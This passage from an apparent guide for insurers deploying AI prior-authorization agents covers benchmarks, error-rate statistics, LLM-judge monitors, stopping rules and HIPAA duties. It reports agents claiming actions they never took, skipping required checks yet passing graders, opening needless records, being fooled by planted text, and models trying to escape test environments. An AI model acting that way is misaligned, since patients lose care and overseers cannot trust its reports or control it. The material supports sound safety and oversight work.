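*FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) tests only whether agents can answer questions from patient records. Some of its questions have no relevant results in the record, so they are useful for checking whether an agent can report "not found".

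Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, set 100 much longer tasks based on real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The tasks took an average of 27 tool calls, and software checked whether the agent had really created the orders. Each of 12 models tried every task three times. Five of the results were:

| Model | Tasks completed per attempt | Tasks completed in all three attempts |
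|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% |

These scores date from May 2026, and newer models would probably do better. The tasks are also harder than checking for six weeks of physiotherapy. The gap between the two columns matters more to an insurer, because it means a model can complete a task once and fail it the next time. An insurer should therefore run each past case several times.

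When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed to carry out an action, they had usually written the correct action in a note but never created the order. An insurer's agent could similarly tell a clinician that it has asked for the physiotherapy notes when it hasn't. The insurer can catch this by comparing the agent's reports with the log of its tool calls.

### Why a high score doesn't make an agent safe

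An agent can reach the right answer in an unsafe way. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took 38 correct MedAgentBench runs in which a laboratory check came before an order. Ghafouri then deleted the check from each run and kept the order. The benchmark's grader passed all 38 edited versions.

The fault was much rarer in unaltered runs. Ghafouri tested two open-weight models, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, on the MedAgentBench tasks and 15 new ones. The models passed 48% and 45% of their runs, respectively. In nine of the 587 passing runs, the agent correctly placed no order but had never looked up the result that justified that decision. Similarly, an agent that approved every injection without opening a note would be right whenever the patient qualified.

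An agent can also score higher by opening more of the chart. GPT-5.5 averaged 42 tool calls per task on PhysicianBench, compared with 25 for Claude Opus 4.6, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this deeper search helped it get the facts right. Their scoring covers retrieval, reasoning, action and documentation, with no penalty for opening records the task didn't need. Neither PhysicianBench nor MedAgentBench includes planted false text in its records, so a high score isn't evidence that an agent resists manipulation.

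*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) measures safety separately and counts holding back as a valid outcome. Of the 16 models it tested, even leading ones with high diagnostic accuracy violated safety constraints in over half of the high-risk cases. An insurer should set separate pass marks for correct decisions, needless access to records and resistance to manipulation, so that a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another.

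### How many clean cases a claim needs

An agent that makes one harmful error in every 200 cases would get through 300 past cases without one about 22% of the time.

Statisticians express this uncertainty as an upper 95% bound. If the error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *np* is about 3 and the bound is about 3/*n*. The bound rises if the test finds errors:

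| Independent cases | No harmful errors | One harmful error | Three harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.26% |

Testing an agent on 300 cases without a harmful error supports a claim that its harmful error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 such cases support a claim that it is below 0.1%. For an insurer with 10,000 injection requests, even a 0.1% error rate would mean ten harmful errors a year.

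The rule is easy to misuse. If only 20 of the 300 cases were spinal injections, the bound for injections is about 14%. Requests that one clinic wrote from a single template aren't independent, and neither are repeat runs of the same case. Cases that developers used to fix the agent don't count. The bound also assumes that the clinicians notice every harmful error. If they notice 80%, finding no harmful errors in 300 cases only supports a bound of about 1.25%.

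### Why the rule fails against an attacker

The 3/*n* rule applies to cases drawn at random from those the agent will handle, but an attacker chooses which cases to submit. Suppose one upload in 100,000 contains wording that fools the agent. A random test of 3,000 uploads has a 97% chance of missing that wording, but a clinic that discovers it can use it in every request.

An attacker can also keep trying. If each altered upload independently has a 1% chance of working, someone who sends 300 has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

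Adding more random cases does little about this. The insurer needs testers who revise their attacks after each failure, and it should report what they tried and for how long instead of an error rate. The testers can also check the surrounding code without finding wording that fools the model. They assume the model has already been fooled, enter "Earlier approval: yes" directly into the form, and check that the code still blocks the approval.

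### What to watch after launch

| Measure | How to get it | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Needless record access | Compare the log of tool calls with the field list | A faulty gate, a new tool or a list that is too short |
| Missing source links | Count statements with no working link to a passage | Invented facts, or a fault in the document software |
| Decisions changed on appeal | Track outcomes for each service | Wrong denials, but only among people who appeal |
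| Differences between patient groups | Compare approvals, errors and waiting times | Bias, or a different mix of requests |
| Time to decision | Track the median and the slowest 5% | A backlog among cases that need a person |
| Shifts after a model update | Rerun a fixed set of past cases | A new version that decides differently |

Clinicians should reread a sample of cases from each group to see whether the error rates differ, because a gap in approval rates between groups doesn't prove bias. KFF describes a study of algorithms that used healthcare costs as a proxy for medical need. The algorithms greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, whose costs were often lower because they had less access to care.

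The injection workflow could have a similar fault, because its claims check delays patients who paid cash for physiotherapy or recently changed insurer. The monitoring team needs data on race, language and income to find such patterns, but the agent doesn't need that data.

An update can change individual decisions without changing the overall approval rate. For example, the old and new versions could each approve 700 of 1,000 test cases but disagree on 60 cases, with each version approving 30 that the other doesn't. Clinicians should read those 60 cases. The insurer should also run the old version twice on the same cases to see how many decisions change without any update. After a model change, the count of clean cases restarts from zero.

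#### Using a second model as a monitor

People can't read every run, so an insurer may want a second model to look for errors. Ghafouri tested six open-weight models as judges on 416 runs, each with one planted error. Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs, and they couldn't detect errors that left the answer unchanged.

The judges did far better when they could see the tool calls and the record system's responses. When shown the full run, including the agent's reasoning, a majority of judges caught 87% of the planted errors. A rule-based checker caught 71%, and the two together caught 97%. But the majority caught only 35% of cases where the agent misreported a value from the record, and seeing the agent's reasoning made the judges worse at spotting these.

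False alarms would be a burden in ordinary use. If 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be real. The tasks were also short, and real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

### What appeals leave out

Appeals are easy to count but cover few denials. At the Medicare Advantage rates Carroll cites, 1,000 denials lead to about 117 appeals, of which about 96 succeed. Nobody looks again at the other 883. The share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from just under 10%, if all 883 were correct, to 98%, if none were. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because some appeals succeed on documents the insurer hadn't seen.

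The share of all denials that are wrong is probably below 82%, the share of appeals that succeed, because people tend to appeal the cases they expect to win. Reversals can also fall without any improvement in the decisions. If the agent's denial letters become harder to understand, fewer patients will appeal and the insurer will reverse fewer denials.

The remedy is to have a clinician reread a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. If the clinician rereads 200 of the 883 and finds 16 wrong, the best estimate is about 70 wrong denials among the 883, with a plausible range of roughly 40 to 110. Approvals need a separate sample because almost nobody appeals them.

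### State duties to review and open the tools

California requires insurers to assess their AI tools periodically and revise them to maximise accuracy and reliability, according to KFF. California and Maryland require insurers to let the state inspect and audit the tools, the Kansas Legislative Research Department notes. The Texas insurance commissioner may inspect an automated review system at any time.

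By early April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on a 2023 model bulletin from the NAIC. Under the bulletin, regulators can ask how an insurer or its vendor developed and uses an AI system, and can request the system's validation, testing and audit results. The bulletin applies to state-regulated insurance, so it generally doesn't cover self-insured employer plans.

An inspector may want to reconstruct a decision from a year ago, so the insurer should record which versions of the model, instructions, tools and coverage criterion it used for each case. It should also keep failed test results, which help explain why it changed the agent.

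### When to stop the agent

The insurer should write its stopping rules before launch, because staff with a backlog will be reluctant to switch the agent off. The rules might look like this:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent sends PHI to an unapproved destination | Software stops the whole agent |
| The log of tool calls stops recording | Software cuts off all record access |
| A denial goes out without a clinician's decision | Software blocks all further decisions and letters |
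| The agent uses one patient's record in another's case | Staff stop the agent and clear its memory |
| A forged page or planted text changes a decision | Staff suspend automatic approvals and search other uploads for the same text |
| Rereads find too many wrong approvals | Clinicians review every request for that service |
| An update changes more decisions than repeat runs do | Staff restore the previous version |

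"Too many" errors should be defined as a specific number. Suppose the insurer accepts a 1% error rate and a clinician rereads 350 approvals. At that rate, the sample would contain three or four errors on average, and eight or more less than 3% of the time, so eight is a reasonable trigger.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic stop for the company's own tests. When a classifier detects that a model is trying to escape the test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

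Staff should stop the agent by revoking its login and disabling its tools, so that stopping it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Anyone on duty should have the authority to do this. Staff should also practise stopping the agent midway through a request, for instance after it has changed a status but before the letter has gone out.

### What happens to waiting cases

When the agent stops, its waiting requests should go to people in order of urgency and deadline. Software should not approve or deny them by default. Approving everything, as Innovaccer planned to do, removes the check on unnecessary procedures. Leaving requests in a queue can result in denials, because Medicaid managed care rules treat a request still undecided at the deadline as denied.

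The insurer needs to plan for the extra work. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests a day. Software normally approves 700, and five clinicians review the other 300. Reviewing all 1,000 at six minutes each would take 100 hours a day, which would require about 17 clinicians working six hours each. With five clinicians, the queue would grow by 700 requests a day.

Some of the work can continue without the agent. Ordinary code can still approve requests that can be decided from the insurer's claims history alone. Trained staff can approve other clear cases, since most laws require a clinician only for medical denials. The medical director might also suspend prior authorization for a few low-risk services until a fixed date. Those services would go ahead without review, but a named person would have weighed the risk of each.

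### Finding and reopening affected decisions

Suppose a model update on 3 March causes the agent to skip scanned pages, and the insurer notices on 24 March. The insurer should search for affected requests from the date of the update, not the date of the first complaint. If the new version handled 6,000 requests, a log that records document types and model versions might let the insurer recheck only the 900 with scanned attachments instead of all 6,000.

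People should then decide the affected cases again from the source documents, without the agent's summary. Denials and closed cases come first, because those patients may be going without care. Approvals for injections not yet given are also urgent. The insurer should contact the patients and clinics itself, since few patients would appeal. If the agent wrote anything false in a record, staff need to correct the entry and check any later decision that relied on it.

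### When HIPAA requires notice

A wrong decision isn't necessarily a HIPAA breach, and a breach can occur even when the decision is right. The insurer has to check for both:

| What the agent did | Reopen the decision? | Notify patients of a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the discharge letter | Yes | No, if it opened only what it needed |
| Opened whole charts, but sent nothing outside | If the extra data may have affected it | Yes, unless a risk assessment shows a low probability of compromise |
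| Sent a summary to the wrong clinic | Not for that reason alone | Probably, unless the assessment shows the same |
| Quoted another patient's notes in a letter | Yes | Probably, to the patient whose notes it quoted |

HIPAA's 60-day limit for notifying patients starts on the first day the insurer knew of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence, so leaving a log unread doesn't extend the deadline. An insurer that took 72 days to notice a misdirected chart, as long as Anthropic took to notice the false tip, could have trouble showing that it had been diligent.

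A vendor that discovers a breach must tell the insurer, also within 60 days. If the vendor legally acts under the insurer's control, the insurer's own deadline runs from the vendor's discovery, so the contract should require notice within a few days. The insurer reports breaches affecting fewer than 500 people to HHS once a year. It must also notify the media in any state where a breach affects more than 500 residents. Some state laws set shorter deadlines.

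### Starting again

Before restarting the agent, the insurer should add the failed cases to its fixed test set, rerun the tests that should have caught the fault, and find out why they didn't. After the restart, a clinician should review every decision, as at launch. Whoever is responsible for clearing the backlog should not approve the restart.
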